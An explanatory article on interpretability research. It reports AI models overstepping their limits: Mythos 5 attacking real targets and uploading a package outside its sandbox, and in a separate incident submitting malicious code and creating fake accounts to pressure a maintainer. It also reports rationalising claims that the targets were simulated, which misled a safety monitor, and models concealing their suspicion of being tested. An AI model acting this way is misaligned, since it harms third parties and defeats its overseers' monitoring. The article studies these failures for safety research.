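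Anthropic first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew this conclusion, saying it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements. Its researchers then looked for signs of a mismatch between the models' activations and their statements. Besides NLAs, they used the template lens, or T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

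| Sign | How often it appeared | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| T-lens: words like "perhaps" where Mythos called the environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in matched text |
| NLA: "this is real" where Mythos called the environment simulated | 44 of 234 actions | None given |
| NLA: rationalisation when Mythos said its actions were harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers | None given |
| NLA: rationalisation when another model, from a second incident, said it would spare real targets but carried on | 10 of 210 answers | No reliable sign in answers where it stopped |

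Anthropic rightly calls this evidence weak. Some NLA descriptions are made up, and some have an innocent explanation. If a model is writing an argument that its environment is simulated, "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text. The comparison in the last row may also be less useful than it looks. Of the 225 answers in which that model said it would spare real targets, only 15 didn't carry on. If those 15 were the comparison group, researchers would expect fewer than one sign of rationalisation among them even if the rate were the same in both groups.

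Behavioural experiments were more informative. When separate copies of Mythos saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident Mythos had clearly said so for only 1% of its actions. The researchers also edited the transcript at the point just before Mythos committed to the upload and let it continue from there. Adding signs of a real system raised the share of continuations that acknowledged the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but Mythos still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

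These interventions changed the text, so they show what information changed the behaviour but not which features or circuits were responsible. Anthropic's researchers couldn't find a single cause in training either. Classifiers flagged milder forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training, so training didn't seem to reinforce it. These rates show how behaviour changed during training but not how a mechanism formed.

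One transcript also can't show how common a behaviour is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

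*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos often attacked even in versions where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos. This replication makes it much less likely that the original incident was a fluke, but the internal cause is still unknown.

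### Changes of strategy

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on them.

Nanda, who leads the team, considers the Sonnet 4.5 case a model for such work because a single subtraction solved a practical problem without any contribution from the effort to understand networks almost completely. He recommends choosing a long-term goal, such as stopping future models from noticing tests, and then a proxy task that researchers can measure on current models. He still sees a place for curiosity-driven research, but his team aims to check after about two weeks whether it has produced something testable.

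A proxy task can mislead, however. If researchers judge a steering method by how rarely the model mentions being tested, the method could succeed by stopping the model from mentioning its suspicion without removing the suspicion itself. The NLA results suggest this is a realistic worry, since Opus 4.6 often seemed to suspect a test without saying so.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team explained why it had changed its priorities. It now concentrates on monitoring models for misalignment they don't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey gives the declining visibility of models' reasoning as one reason. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is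 harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor even when the model writes plenty of it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A monitor that reads activations might avoid this problem, but the weak NLA results from the same incident suggest that such monitors aren't yet reliable enough to replace other kinds.

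### The case for continuing reverse engineering

The strongest reason to continue is that investigations like these usually begin after someone has noticed a problem. testingthewaters recalls that Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2021 that reverse engineering might help people anticipate safety problems in models not yet built. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. Targeted tests can cover that scenario from now on, but someone has to think of each new scenario before it can be tested.

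Case reports are also better at finding a fault than at ruling one out. An NLA can suggest that a model was thinking about a grader, but the lack of such a finding doesn't show that the model wasn't. To be confident that a model has no hidden goal, researchers would need something much closer to a complete account of it. Nanda considers this too narrow an aim for the field and would rather build a rigorous case about what a model did and why. That would help developers respond to an incident but would not give them the assurance the older programme was meant to provide.

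Practical work also draws on tools from the ambitious programme. The attribution graph that supported the account of the rigged calculator came out of years of work on breaking models into parts. The Sonnet 4.5 intervention needed none of that work, so the argument that practical work depends on the ambitious programme is stronger for diagnosing a behaviour than for suppressing one.

Ambitious research still attracts commercial interest too. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes talks in 2026 between OpenAI and Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons. A more persuasive argument for this research would be a case where researchers examined a model's internals before release and found a serious problem that behavioural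 tests had missed.
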